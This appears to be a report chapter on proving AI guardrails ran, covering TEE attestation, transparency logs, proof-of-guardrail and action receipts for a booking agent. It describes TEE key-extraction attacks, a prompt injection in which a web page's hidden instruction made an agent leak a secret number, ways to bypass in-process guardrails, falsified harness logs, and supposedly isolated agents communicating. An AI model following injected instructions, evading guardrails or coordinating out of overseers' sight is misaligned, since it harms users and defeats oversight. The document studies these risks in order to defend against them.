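SGX is an older Intel technology that protects part of a program instead of a whole VM. Researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium and the University of Birmingham developed the Battering RAM attack. According to Keysight (2025), a maker of electronic test equipment, the attack's interposer behaves normally while the server starts and passes the start-up checks. It then makes two memory addresses point to the same location, so that the attacker can copy encrypted data from one protected area to another. WireTap only reads data passing to and from memory, without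 changing it. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) explains that WireTap's makers built a dictionary matching encrypted text to the original data.

In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), the group behind WireTap, extended their listening attack from DDR4, the older type of server memory, to DDR5. A verifier can therefore no longer avoid the attack by insisting on newer machines. Previous work had put the cost of the equipment for such an attack at around 170,000 dollars, but the group built theirs with second-hand parts, tweezers and a soldering iron.

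The researchers targeted the key that Intel's chips use to vouch for other keys. To sign something, the chip picks a secret number k and processes it in small chunks, fetching an entry from a table in memory for each one. The researchers learned what each table entry looks like when encrypted, watched which ones the chip fetched, and worked out k from them. In this type of signature, the published values r and s satisfy s = (z + r·d)/k in modular arithmetic, where z comes from the message and d is the private key, so knowing k let the researchers solve for d from a single signature.

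With that key, the researchers could sign any report from a machine that Intel's system showed as fully up to date. They ran AI software with no protection and still passed the checks. To pass Nvidia's check, they presented a report from a GPU in a different computer. In the booking example, the travel company could send every customer a perfect report for guardrail 1.4 from a server without a guardrail. A nonce would not help, because the company could sign a new report for each customer.

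The demonstration on AMD was narrower. Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from a standard encryption library running inside a protected VM, but did not report extracting AMD's own attestation key this way. Still, a thief who stole the key that secures the customer's connection could impersonate the VM for as long as customers accepted the attestation report that goes with that key.

Neither chip maker treated this as a flaw in its products. AMD states in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP and that it plans no mitigations. Intel repeated that such attacks are out of scope, and listed recent server chips up to the Xeon 6 among those affected. Chuang and colleagues report that, according to Intel, an update cannot change how existing chips encrypt memory, and they expect such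 attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

The makers' position is reasonable for the product they sell, since a cloud customer can choose a provider with good physical security, but it is little help to people who want to check a company that runs its own servers. Meta argues that defeating its attestation method would require collusion with its hardware vendors, and treats such collusion as out of scope. That claim seems too strong, because the Battering RAM attack falsified AMD's reports without AMD's help, although only on machines with the older memory. Meta's white paper also lists physical attacks as a threat and data-centre security as one of the defences, but Meta's own staff provide that security.

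The attacker does not need access to the data centre. Hess and colleagues describe engineers who buy an ordinary AMD chip, steal its key elsewhere, and bring only that key into the company's network. A verifier can prevent this by accepting reports only from listed chips, if someone trustworthy can confirm where those chips are. Some blockchain projects had let anyone with a valid report join, but began adopting such lists and location checks after the TEE.fail attack.

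In October 2026 Imamura still considered these attacks a reason to have a neutral third party host any machine whose reports matter, and suggested cloud companies as natural candidates. This is practical for the travel company, which could rent its servers from a large cloud provider. The customer's app could then accept only chips that the provider confirms are in its buildings, so the travel company would need an accomplice at the provider to carry out an attack. Developers who own their data centres, as Meta does, would have to let outsiders inspect the machines or put the machines in cases that reveal tampering. Trail of Bits recommended tamper-evident protection to Meta.

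Chip makers also make mistakes that attackers can exploit without physically tampering with the hardware. In February 2025 Google found that AMD used an insecure hash when checking the signatures on microcode, the low-level instructions inside its processors. According to a timeline on the site Unmitigated Risk, an attacker could have loaded malicious microcode on machines running SEV-SNP. Because of flaws like this, the app has to check firmware versions, and a report that was once convincing may deserve less trust after a new flaw is found.

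### What a valid report proves

Suppose the customer's app accepts a report at 14:05, and at 14:20 the agent tries to buy the 640-dollar flight. The nonce shows that the chip signed the report after the app asked for it, but the launch digest in the report was recorded when the VM started, perhaps nine days earlier. Ménétrey, Göttel and colleagues (2022) note in *An Exploratory Study of Attestation Mechanisms for Trusted Execution Environments* that an SEV-SNP machine can request a report at any time, whereas earlier versions of AMD's technology could do so only at launch. Each new report from the same running VM still contains the same launch digest, with a newer signature.

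Cohere therefore overstates slightly when it says frequent checks reflect the environment's current state. If an intruder exploited a bug on the sixth day and changed the limit in the guardrail's memory, the launch digest would stay the same. A register that records newly loaded files might reveal some intrusions, but it would not reveal an intrusion that only altered data already in memory. Regular restarts, which Meta uses, limit how long such a change can last.

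The customer can therefore conclude that a VM that started from exactly these files holds the key to this connection. To conclude this, the customer must trust AMD that the chip is genuine and the host that nobody has attached anything to it. The customer must also trust the auditor that the measurement corresponds to guardrail 1.4, and somebody must have confirmed that the measured code checks its settings. If the guardrail needs a GPU, the customer must trust Nvidia too. The customer relies much less than before on the travel company's own word, provided that the company is neither the host nor the source of the reference value.

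The attestation report does not show that the 640-dollar payment went through the guardrail, because the hotel-booking tool can still charge a card directly from inside a correctly measured VM. It also covers only the server that answered this customer. Another customer's app might connect to a server with a different measurement that the travel company has approved only for that customer.

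## Public logs and what outsiders can inspect in deployed systems

An attestation report covers only one server, so the travel company could still give different customers different guardrails. If each customer's app downloads its list of acceptable measurements from the company, the company could send an auditor's app the measurement for guardrail 1.4 and send everyone else the measurement for a version that never asks for approval. All the reports would be genuine, and every app would accept its server. The auditor would see a 640-dollar payment wait for approval, while other customers' payments went through without it.

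A transparency log makes it hard for a company to hide a weaker version of its software. The log is a public record of released artifacts that its operator can add to but should never rewrite. If the app accepts a measurement only with proof that the log contains it, the company must publish the weaker version's measurement before customers can connect to that version. The auditor can then see that two versions exist and ask why. Logs therefore provide evidence for the fourth premise of the booking argument, that all users get publicly recorded versions.

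Somebody has to watch a public log for suspicious entries, as with Sigstore's. Outsiders already do similar work through the public registry *Is private inference real yet?*, which rechecks AI providers' attestation evidence every day.

### Proofs from a four-entry log

Most logs use a Merkle tree, the structure that Kettle uses to combine the digests of a build's inputs. They do this because downloading and searching a long log would be slow for an app, and a single search would not show whether the operator had removed an entry.

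Suppose the log has four entries, for guardrail versions 1.1 to 1.4, with the digests A, B, C and D. The operator hashes A and B together to get AB, and C and D together to get CD. Hashing AB with CD gives the root, a single digest that depends on every entry. The operator signs and publishes the root.

To prove that the log contains version 1.4, the operator sends the app an inclusion proof, which consists of only the digests C and AB. The app computes D from the measurement in the server's attestation report, hashes C with D, and then hashes AB with the result. If the final digest matches the signed root, version 1.4 is in the log, because any other values would in practice give a different root. In a log with a million entries, the proof needs only 20 digests.

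A consistency proof shows that the operator has only added entries. Suppose an auditor saved the root, which was the hash of AB with C, when the log had three entries. The operator now sends AB, C and D, and the auditor uses them to recalculate the old and new roots. In the table, H(x, y) is the hash of x and y together.

| Proof | Values from the operator | Calculation | Required result |
|---|---|---|---|
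| Inclusion of version 1.4 | C, AB | H(AB, H(C, D)) | The current root |
| Consistency with the three-entry log | AB, C, D | H(AB, C) | The saved root |
| | | H(AB, H(C, D)) | The current root |

If the operator has replaced the entry for version 1.2, both B and AB have changed. The old value of AB produces only the saved root and the new value produces only the current root, so the proof fails.

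### When the operator shows two histories

Both proofs can succeed even if the operator shows the customer and the auditor different logs, which security researchers call a split view. Suppose the fourth entry is D in the auditor's log but X, the entry for the weaker version, in the customer's. The first three entries are the same, so both logs are consistent with the three-entry root. The customer's app finds X in a properly signed log, and the auditor never sees X.

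The operator must then keep showing the customer and the auditor different logs forever, because no later log can extend both versions. If the customer and the auditor ever compare signed roots, they will find two different ones for a log of four entries, which proves that the operator cheated.

Few customers will make that comparison, so some logs use witnesses, independent organisations that do it for them. Each witness keeps the last root it signed, and signs a new one only if a consistency proof shows that the new log extends the old one. A witness that has signed the root with D will therefore refuse to sign the root with X.

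The app can then require signatures from several witnesses. If it requires three out of five, two conflicting logs need six signatures between them, so at least one witness must have signed both. If it requires four, at least three witnesses must have signed both, but two witnesses with broken servers can hold up a release.

*Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi et al., 2026) describes an alternative in which the log's own software runs inside a TEE. The trusted code keeps track of the latest entry, so the operator cannot rewrite the log or go back to an old copy. This removes the need for witnesses within one log, but customers have to trust the hardware. An operator could also run two such logs, each with a valid attestation report, so customers still need a way to tell which log their server uses.

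### Digests and readable files

When a new digest appears in the log, outsiders know that the company has released something and when, but not whether it fixes a spelling mistake or removes the spending limit. If the company also publishes the program, a specialist can disassemble it and look for the comparison with 500 dollars, but this is slow. Published source code is much easier to read, but somebody has to check that it matches the program, for example with a reproducible build.

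Companies differ in how much they let outsiders inspect. *OpenPcc* (2026), which presents an open system for private AI processing, criticises Google's Private AI Compute because its source is closed and outsiders have no program to inspect. Meta and Apple both give outsiders more to inspect.

### What Meta records for WhatsApp

Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, runs the log for WhatsApp's Private Processing. Before Meta puts a new artifact into service, it sends Cloudflare the artifact's digest and receives a signature with a timestamp. WhatsApp accepts only servers that can present valid signatures for their artifacts. In the October 2026 version of its white paper, Meta lists five types of artifact.

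| Artifact | Digest in the log | File open to eligible researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Programs, including the VM images | Yes | Yes |
| Lists of withdrawn artifacts | Yes | Yes |
| Identities of approved host machines | Yes | Yes |
| Models | Yes | No |
| System prompts | Yes | No |

According to a footnote in the paper, this log is "a simple log maintained by a third party", not a Merkle tree. WhatsApp therefore relies on Cloudflare's signature, although the paper elsewhere calls this an inclusion proof. Cloudflare could in theory sign an artifact for Meta and leave it off the public list. Cloudflare numbers its signatures consecutively, so a missing entry should leave a gap, but outsiders have no mathematical proof that the list is complete. Cloudflare's log is still much better than one Meta runs itself, since Meta would need Cloudflare's help to cheat.

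Meta promises only "eligible researchers" access to the files marked as open, which suggests that it decides who qualifies. It says these researchers will be able to run the files in conditions close to those of the real service. Meta may hold back a repaired program, typically for up to 90 days, if another company has told it about the security flaw in confidence. Meta releases the basic VM image every week, and each version expires after a few weeks, so a delayed image could be out of use before any researcher sees it.

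Meta logs the private files, so every prompt needs an entry, which makes it harder to give one person a different prompt in secret. Meta probably withholds the contents to protect commercial secrets. It says the private files contain no code, and it loads models in a format that cannot carry hidden programs. This supports a privacy claim fairly well, because a model can't send messages to Meta unless the surrounding program lets it.

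Web search is an exception because the model turns the user's request into a search query, which leaves the TEE as readable text and passes through Meta's servers. Code limits each request to five queries of at most 100 characters each, but the private model and prompt determine what the queries contain. Users can see every query in the app, so they can catch a bad one, but only after it has been sent.

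The log entry closest to the travel company's 500-dollar limit is a file of "thresholds for integrity checks". At Meta, "integrity" usually refers to work against abuse and harmful content, so these numbers may determine when a classifier's score leads to action. The thresholds have their own entry but do not clearly belong to any of the five types. They aren't programs, so Meta's promise to keep no code private does not cover them. If Meta treats them like prompts, outsiders could see that a threshold had changed but not whether the check had become stricter.

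### Who gets which logged version

The travel company could still cheat even with a complete log. Suppose versions 1.3 and 1.4 are both in the log, but 1.3 has a weaker guardrail. The company could send auditors to servers running 1.4 and everyone else to servers running 1.3, and every app would find its server's version in the log.

Meta limits this by making old versions expire and by trying to choose a server without knowing who is asking. It can also withdraw a version early by adding it to a list that it publishes every three hours. To hide who is asking, the app uses a credential that proves it belongs to a WhatsApp user without identifying the person, and another company, Fastly, relays the request so that Meta does not see the user's IP address. For some features, later messages go directly to the chosen server and may reveal that address.

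The booking agent needs the customer's name to buy a ticket, but the app could withhold the name until it has an encrypted connection to the VM. If it did, any special treatment for auditors would have to be in the measured code or its settings, where an inspector could find it.

WhatsApp users can also turn on reports of their own requests, which include the attestation report, the digests of some shared files and Cloudflare's signatures. Researchers could collect these reports from volunteers and check whether everyone was getting the same versions. The reports are off by default and contain the user's messages, which volunteers would have to remove before sharing a report.

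### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. Apple publishes the software images that the servers run, along with part of the source code. Researchers can run the same software on their own machines in Apple's Virtual Research Environment. Users can check their devices for a record of the server software that handled their requests.

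Outsiders have found flaws in the system. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) describes one for which Apple paid a researcher 150,000 dollars. Apple has also commissioned an independent audit of the controls over its provisioning system, which prepares servers for use. Such audits can cover internal work that researchers cannot observe from published software.

Until 2026, PCC ran only on Apple's chips in Apple's data centres. Anyone who distrusted Apple had little reason to believe the hardware's signature, because Apple had made the hardware. On 8 June 2026, Apple announced that it was extending PCC to Google's cloud (MacRumors, 2026). Those servers use Intel processors with TDX, Nvidia GPUs and Google's Titan security chip. Google Cloud says that the software on the host machines is open source.

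In *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, Apple promises to publish every program for the new servers and let researchers use live machines through its bug bounty programme. Apple also keeps an append-only ledger of the Google hardware in the system and requires attestation from at least two independent vendors for components that could leak user data. Both measures should make it harder to repeat an attack like TEE.fail, because an attacker who had extracted Intel's signing key would also have to defeat the other vendor's check and appear to be using a machine listed in the ledger.

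The move to Google's cloud may therefore give sceptics better evidence, although it adds companies that could make mistakes. Apple said in June that it would phase in all the protections during a summer preview, so the servers may not have matched its description from the first day.

### A check that the servers seem to skip

Even with this published material, outsiders cannot easily tell whether the source code matches the running service. *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues, 2026) points out that Apple has published only part of the source and that researchers cannot reproduce the builds. The programs also lack the internal names that would help a reader follow them.

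The researchers examined the software on Apple's devices and then tested how the servers responded to altered credentials. Each device has a long-lived token, which shows that it may use PCC, and a supply of one-time tokens, and it sends one of each with every request. The one-time token gets the request through the gateway, and the server that runs the model checks the long-lived token. Apple includes the long-lived token partly so that it can act against abuse in future.

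When Dittmar and colleagues replaced the whole long-lived token with zeros, Apple's AI features stopped working. They then blanked one field at a time. The servers rejected a token without its "challenge" or its key identifier, but accepted one without its signature. The servers also accepted a token with its type, random number and signature all blank. The published source code contains a check of this signature, but the researchers conclude that it does not seem to be active.

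Other tests contradicted Apple's descriptions. Apple's documentation says the server verifies that the one-time token came from the long-lived token, but requests still worked when the researchers swapped in tokens from another Mac. Some one-time tokens worked two to five times.

The immediate danger is small because an attacker still needs a valid one-time token. Dittmar and colleagues warn that the missing check could matter more if Apple starts using the long-lived token to block abusers. They reported their findings to Apple before submitting the paper. They say Apple clarified its documentation but did not change the protocol or the checks.

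The researchers inferred from the servers' behaviour that the check was missing, so other explanations are possible. A setting might turn the check off, or the published source might differ from the version in use. Someone could probably find out by tracing the check through the published server image. Anyone who read only the source would have believed that the servers verified the signature, and would have found no reason to doubt it in the attestation reports. The travel company could mislead its customers in the same way, by publishing source code that compares each payment with 500 dollars and running it with the comparison turned off.

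### From privacy claims to safety claims

Meta and Apple built these systems to show users that their data stay private. The same methods could support the claim about guardrail 1.4, but the travel company would need to log the guardrail and its rules file as well as the program that calls them. It would also need to publish the rules file itself, or let an independent auditor read it and sign its digest. A booking app could then require a signed entry for the rules file, as WhatsApp does for its artifacts, and check that the file sets the limit at 500 dollars.

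This works because customers want the spending limit and have a reason to reject a server without it. Many safety controls instead restrain the user. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon would welcome a server with no filter and would be unlikely to report it. Someone else has to check the filter, and checking one connection is not enough, because even a single unfiltered server could be dangerous.

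Outsiders would therefore need evidence about every server that runs the model. Meta's and Apple's lists of approved machines are a useful start, but they include only machines the companies have enrolled. A developer could prove that every listed server has the filter and still offer the same model elsewhere without it. Anthropic's unfiltered feedback platforms were one example. To rule out unlisted servers, an auditor would probably have to examine where the developer keeps copies of the model and what its other computers are doing.

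Outside testers would also need permission to send harmful requests and see how the real service responds. Apple does not offer a general programming interface for PCC. Dittmar and colleagues had to disable security features on a Mac to send their own prompts, and they hit limits on the number of requests. Such limits are a sensible protection against abuse, but they also hinder safety testing.

### Looking for misuse in private conversations

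Private processing can prevent a developer's staff from reviewing suspicious conversations, because the developer cannot read them. Some misuse shows up only across several conversations. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) gives the examples of people who repeatedly probe safeguards, coordinate across accounts or disguise threats as routine research. An agent that keeps working after a user tells it to stop may also look normal to a monitor that sees only one step.

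One answer is to keep the data temporarily. According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), Anthropic required businesses that wanted to use Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to accept 30 days of data retention. Some companies could not accept this rule because they have promised their own clients that nobody else will hold their data. Anthropic later agreed to soften it.

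In August, OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, which uses automated systems to look for patterns across a customer's related interactions. The interactions stay on the customer's own infrastructure or in storage encrypted with the customer's keys. If the systems find a problem, OpenAI's staff learn only its category and severity. The customer gets the full alert and may share more with OpenAI, for instance to appeal.

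This arrangement protects honest customers well, but it leaves OpenAI with little evidence when a customer misuses the model. Staff must decide whether to act from only a category and a severity rating, because only the customer can show them the conversation, and the customer may have good reason not to. Outsiders would also find it hard to measure how much misuse the system misses, because nobody at OpenAI can read a sample of the unflagged conversations. Testers could partly solve this by opening accounts and planting known examples of misuse.

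A dishonest monitor could also leak someone's private text gradually through its alerts. If each alert has one of 16 categories and one of four severity levels, there are 64 possible combinations, so each alert can carry six bits of information. A thousand alerts could then carry 750 bytes, enough for a paragraph of text. These numbers are invented, but Shiina and colleagues consider cumulative disclosure an open issue for OpenAI's system.

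Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*, reports that OpenAI took a further step towards private processing in November, when it began a pilot in which prompts stay encrypted while attested hardware processes them. Tetali, who leads the OpenAI team that builds such systems, argues in *Improving Safety with Privacy* that they can support strong guardrails without routine human access to conversations. Tetali lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the unsolved problems.

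### A record of everything that leaves

Shiina and colleagues propose a "Confine or Declare" rule for private AI services. User data must stay inside the TEE unless the program first records exactly what it will send, to whom and why. The user can read these records later. Their system, CORDE, keeps the records in a ledger that runs in a separate TEE, and the program may send the data only after the ledger confirms the entry.

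In a demonstration with invented data, a user gave an agent a reference number and asked it to keep the number secret. The user later asked for a café's opening hours. The café's web page contained a hidden instruction to open another web address with the number attached, and the agent did so. Its answer gave only the opening hours, but the ledger contained the full address, including the number.

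The user then sent the provider a summary with the number removed. The provider asked a second agent, working inside the TEE, to read the saved conversation and find the cause. The agent identified the instruction on the web page and reported it without revealing the number. CORDE also recorded this report, so the user could check what the provider had learned.

CORDE also prevents a split view. Before sending any data, the user's app uses a public key to check which ledger the service is using. When the user asks for their records, the ledger signs the number of the latest record. If that number is 7 and the provider delivers only six records, the user knows one is missing.

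Shiina and colleagues ran 723 tasks in which an agent made frequent calls to outside services. The average task took 154.34 seconds with CORDE and 153.66 without it, an increase of 0.44%. All 13,402 requests that reached the outside services matched a record in the ledger. The agent completed only 13% of the tasks, with or without CORDE. It spent nearly all its time waiting for the model, so the relative slowdown would be larger with a faster model, but each record added only about 43 milliseconds.

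CORDE does not prevent leaks, and users have to read their records to notice one. A provider could also record a message in a code that only the provider understands. Shiina and colleagues assume that providers will avoid this because the evidence would remain for others to examine later. That assumption may be reasonable for a large company with a reputation to protect, but less so for a small one that expects to close within a year.

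If the travel company used CORDE, a charge from the hotel-booking tool would appear in the customer's records, because the request to the payment service has to leave the TEE. That charge would also appear on a card statement, so the records would be more useful for actions that don't, such as sending a passport number to the wrong hotel. They would help an outside investigator only if customers chose to share them, since the provider can read only the records addressed to it.

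## Proving that a guardrail ran on an agent's actions

Attestation can show a customer that the travel company's server loaded guardrail 1.4, and a public log can show that other customers get the same version. Neither shows whether the guardrail checked the payment for the 640-dollar flight, so they don't establish the fifth premise of the booking argument, that every covered action passed through the guardrail. Jin and colleagues built a system that proves a guardrail handled a particular response. Proving that the agent did nothing else is much harder, and the travel company can't do it alone.

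### A proof for each response

Proof-of-guardrail divides the agent into a public part and a private part. The public part is a wrapper program, f, which contains the guardrail and its settings. The private part is whatever the developer wants to keep secret, such as the system prompt.

The developer loads the wrapper into a TEE, and the hardware records the wrapper's measurement, m = Hash(f). The wrapper loads the private agent only after this measurement. The agent's files don't affect m, so the developer can keep them secret and change them without publishing a new reference value.

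When a customer sends a request, x, the wrapper runs the agent and passes its inputs, tool calls and outputs through the guardrail to produce a response, r. The wrapper then computes a commitment, Hash(x, r), which is a digest of the request and response together. For each request, the hardware signs a new document containing m and the commitment, and the customer receives this document with the response.

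The customer verifies the hardware's signature and compares m with the reference value for the public wrapper. They also hash the request they sent together with the response they received, and compare the result with the signed commitment. If all three checks pass, a genuine TEE that had loaded this wrapper produced this response to this request.

The commitment does not include the payment, so the customer has to infer from the wrapper's published code, which sends every tool call through the guardrail, that the guardrail checked the payment. The travel company could link the commitment to the payment more directly by adding the amount and payee to the data the wrapper hashes.

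In the researchers' demonstration on the messaging service Telegram, the commitment covers only the response. A user can confirm that the wrapper produced the answer "Yes, that is safe", but not which question it answered. A dishonest developer could obtain that answer to a harmless question and present it as the reply to a dangerous one. The agent also writes "tee_verified: true" in the chat, but any agent could write that line, so the user still has to check the signed document.

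### Speed, cost and errors

Jin and colleagues tested the system on AWS Nitro Enclaves with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can use many tools. The agent used OpenAI's GPT-5.1, which it could reach only through a relay that ran inside the TEE and applied the guardrail.

The researchers tested two guardrails: Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, and Loki, a tool that extracts factual claims from a response and checks them through web searches. When they changed a line of guardrail code, the measurement stopped matching in all ten trials. When they changed the response after signing, the commitment did not match in any of 100 trials. The checks worked as designed in these tests, but the researchers did not test an agent that tried to get around the wrapper from inside.

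| Task | Ordinary server | Proof-of-guardrail | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard check | 0.42 seconds | 0.55 seconds | 30% |
| Response in the Llama Guard test | 2.05 seconds | 2.83 seconds | 38% |
| Loki check | 15.96 seconds | 20.41 seconds | 28% |
| Response in the Loki test | 1.93 seconds | 2.41 seconds | 25% |

Producing the signed document took another tenth of a second, and checking it took about 5 milliseconds. Latency increased by 34% on average. This seems acceptable for a booking agent, since customers already wait several seconds for a flight search.

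The server cost 19.2 cents an hour, 18.5 times as much as the 1.04-cent server that could run OpenClaw without a TEE. It cost more mainly because a Nitro Enclave has to keep the whole guardrail system, including its operating system, in memory. The difference is only about 130 dollars a month for a server that runs continuously.

The guardrails themselves made many mistakes. Llama Guard caught only 54% of the unsafe examples, and 41% of the examples it flagged were safe. Loki caught 81% of the non-factual examples, but 29% of the examples it flagged were factual. A response that Llama Guard wrongly approves still comes with a valid proof.

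Llama Guard also ran outside the TEE. The wrapper reached it through OpenRouter, a company that offers access to many models, so m covered the code that called Llama Guard but not Llama Guard itself. The wrapper can check the outside service's certificate to confirm that it has reached the right company, but Jin and colleagues leave it to the verifier to decide whether to trust that company. In this experiment, "the guardrail ran" meant that the wrapper had requested a verdict from an outside service and applied it.

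### Tuning an agent against a public guardrail

Users can interpret m only if the wrapper and guardrail are public. Jin and colleagues warn that a dishonest developer can then study the guardrail's weaknesses and write prompts that get past it, while still producing valid proofs. Their example is a financial news agent that gives misleading advice. They therefore say nobody should advertise proof-of-guardrail as proof of safety.

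A guardrail that only compares numbers is harder to confuse than a classifier, but the travel company could still tell its agent to split the flight into two charges of 320 dollars. The proof would still be genuine, and the customer couldn't see the instruction because the system prompt is in the private part.

Jin and colleagues recommend that users ask for proof that the agent ran a guardrail the research community considers best practice. That would help against a deliberately weak guardrail, but a developer can also tune an agent to evade a good one. The recommendation also leaves open who would keep the list of approved guardrails.

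### Checking every action, every time

*LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (2025) emphasises that complete mediation requires a system to check every attempt at an action, not just the first. The booking guardrail must therefore check even a second charge to an airline it has already approved.

Many guardrails are libraries that run inside the agent's own program, so they cannot guarantee that they ran on the agent's actions. *Governed MCP* (Son, 2026) describes three ways to bypass such a guardrail. The program can skip the call to the library, replace its checking function with one that approves everything, or change a verdict from "blocked" to "allowed" before the next step reads it. None of these requires a bug in the library, because the library and the agent have the same privileges.

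Proof-of-guardrail has a similar weakness if the private agent can run commands inside the TEE, because those commands might disable the guardrail after the hardware measures it. Jin and colleagues suggest limiting the private part of the agent to prompts, which can't run as code.

Son's solution is an operating system whose kernel, the most privileged part, checks each tool call before it takes effect. Son listed 59 paths from an agent to the rest of the system, which gives an auditor something to check. All 20 registered tools went through the kernel's gateway, as did every function with side effects that sandboxed agents could call. But six of the 21 lower-level system calls reached files or other resources without a check. An earlier version of the paper claimed that all of 123 paths were covered. Son withdrew that claim and now lists the six exceptions. This is one independent researcher's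 system, but it shows how easily a claim of complete mediation, meaning that every path is checked, can be wrong even when that was the designer's main goal.

### Four routes around the booking guardrail

Measuring the hotel-booking tool's code would let an auditor discover that it charges the customer's stored card directly, but would not stop the charge. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a gateway that authorises tool calls, and acknowledges that the gateway governs only the tools routed through it. The paper therefore proposes putting the agent on an internal network whose only exit is the gateway, and keeping all passwords and keys on the gateway. A tool's request then contains a placeholder, which the gateway replaces with the real credential only after authorising the call.

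If the travel company did this, a hotel tool that avoided the gateway would have no card to charge. The hardware would need to measure the gateway, its rules and the network settings. The company would also have to cancel any payment keys the hotel tool had held, because copies might still work elsewhere. New tools are also a risk, which *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026) addresses with a fixed list of permitted tools. The software refuses any other tool before contacting the network, even if the tool's server advertises it.

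If the booking agent delegates hotels to a helper agent on another machine, the first machine's attestation report does not cover the helper, and the guardrail may receive only a message asking the helper to find a room. The simplest restriction is to give the helper no way to pay, so that it has to send any proposed charge back through the guardrail. If the helper needs to pay, its machine needs its own measured guardrail, and the first agent should check the helper's attestation before sending it work. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of secure hardware for agents, describes messages that carry the sender's attested identity for this purpose.

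*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono et al., 2025) describes Omega, a prototype that avoids some of this work by running several agents in one confidential VM. Omega combines digests of each agent's program, model and other components into a single attested identity. More privileged software in the same VM checks tool calls and messages between agents against a policy and records its decisions. Omega treats outside services as untrusted, so it would not control an agent run by the hotel.

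Guardrails that check each agent separately can also miss excessive combined spending. If two agents each pay 320 dollars towards the same flight, each charge can pass its own guardrail even if the total is too high. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) proposes checking agents' observed actions against the job they were authorised to do, and comparing actions across agents in the same cluster. A verifier should also be cautious about assuming that agents are separate, because in August 2026 METR and Redwood Research found that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had communicated (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

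Responsibility is even harder to trace when the helper belongs to another company. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, find that OAuth, a common system for granting software permissions, handles one handover well but not a chain of them. They also cite figures showing that 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared API keys. If the travel company did this, its payment provider could not tell from the key which agent had made a charge.

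The booking agent may also reach its model through another company's interface. The spending limit should still hold, since the guardrail checks the proposed payment whichever model proposed it. But a company that relays messages between the agent and the model could read or change them. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) presents a relay that runs inside a TEE and passes each message unchanged to a fixed provider. Users can check the relay's measurement before sending anything, although this doesn't prove which model the provider runs. Some model providers also run tools on their own servers, where the travel company's guardrail can't intervene. The measured wrapper should turn off any of these tools that can spend money or send out personal data.

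Code that the agent writes is the hardest to control. The guardrail may receive only a request to run a Python program, even though the program contains the instruction to pay 640 dollars. *AgentBouncer* (2026) therefore checks the system calls a program makes as it runs. If a preset profile doesn't cover a call, a language model decides whether the call is necessary and safe. AgentBouncer reuses that decision for repeated requests and can extend it to everything inside a folder. Reusing decisions is sensible for reading files but would be too permissive for payments, which need a new check each time.

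*Connection Escrow* (2026) is stricter about network access. The kernel holds each outgoing connection until an isolated verifier approves it, and refuses the connection if no decision arrives before a deadline. Each approval works for only one connection. The verifier can see the connection's destination but probably not the payment amount, because payment requests are normally encrypted. The travel company would do better to block generated programs from contacting payment services at all, and to measure the settings that enforce the block.

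### Receipts and action logs

A developer can also give customers or auditors a signed record of what an agent did. These records differ mainly in what they cover and who writes them.

| Evidence | Who signs it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-guardrail | TEE hardware | One response, usually the request, and the wrapper that handled them |
| Attested Inference Receipt | A program inside a TEE | One model reply, with digests of the model, request and response |
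| Runtime tool receipt | The agent's own runtime | One tool call and its result |
| Tamper-evident action log | Usually the harness | A sequence of actions |
| Receiver's receipt | The service that got the request | One request and its outcome |

*Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026) proposes a standard receipt for a single inference, meaning one request that a model processes. The July draft expires in January 2027. Each receipt contains the time, a sequence number and a digest of the attestation document from the trusted execution environment (TEE). The program in the TEE signs receipts with its own key, which the hardware attests, typically only at start-up. A valid receipt therefore shows that an attested program's key signed the receipt's contents, but not that the hardware observed the inference.

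Proof-of-guardrail is somewhat stronger because it gets a new hardware signature for each response. But an intruder who took control of the wrapper after it loaded could still get false commitments signed.

The draft receipt is also less informative about guardrails. It has a policy version field, but the program fills this in itself, so "policy 1.4" is only a label unless the verifier confirms that the measurement includes the right guardrail. The receipt has no field for tool calls, although Tsyrulnikov suggests that a later version could include a digest of them. For the 640-dollar flight, the current receipt could cover the model's proposal to pay but not the payment.

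*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes a similar record for funding agencies that use a model to assess applications. The record links the applicant's original file, the cleaned-up text that the model received, the scoring rules and the result. Separate digests of the original file and the cleaned-up text are useful because a program can alter a request before the model sees it. The travel company could also record both the customer's message and the prompt made from it.

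*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) uses receipts from the agent's own runtime to detect when a model misreports its tool results. If the model's answer lists five flights from a search but the receipt lists three, the user can discover the error. The receipts don't protect users from a developer who controls the runtime.

In a tamper-evident log, each entry includes the digest of the previous one, so anyone who edits an old entry breaks the chain. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether this ensures that an agent's record is true. They added such a chain to the harness of aider, a coding agent, and made the harness write false records. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never wrote. The chain passed verification all 28 times, because the records were already false when the harness added them to the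 chain.

A second log, kept outside the harness, exposed all 28 falsehoods. It recorded messages between the harness and the model, as well as the programs and file changes on the computer. In a harder test, Dai and colleagues fixed their comparison rules before collecting any records, and the outside log revealed 64 of 66 alterations. It also revealed unintentional gaps in the harness's own log. When a model sent several tool calls at once, the harness SWE-agent rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. This or a similar rejection left gaps in 19 of 28 runs.

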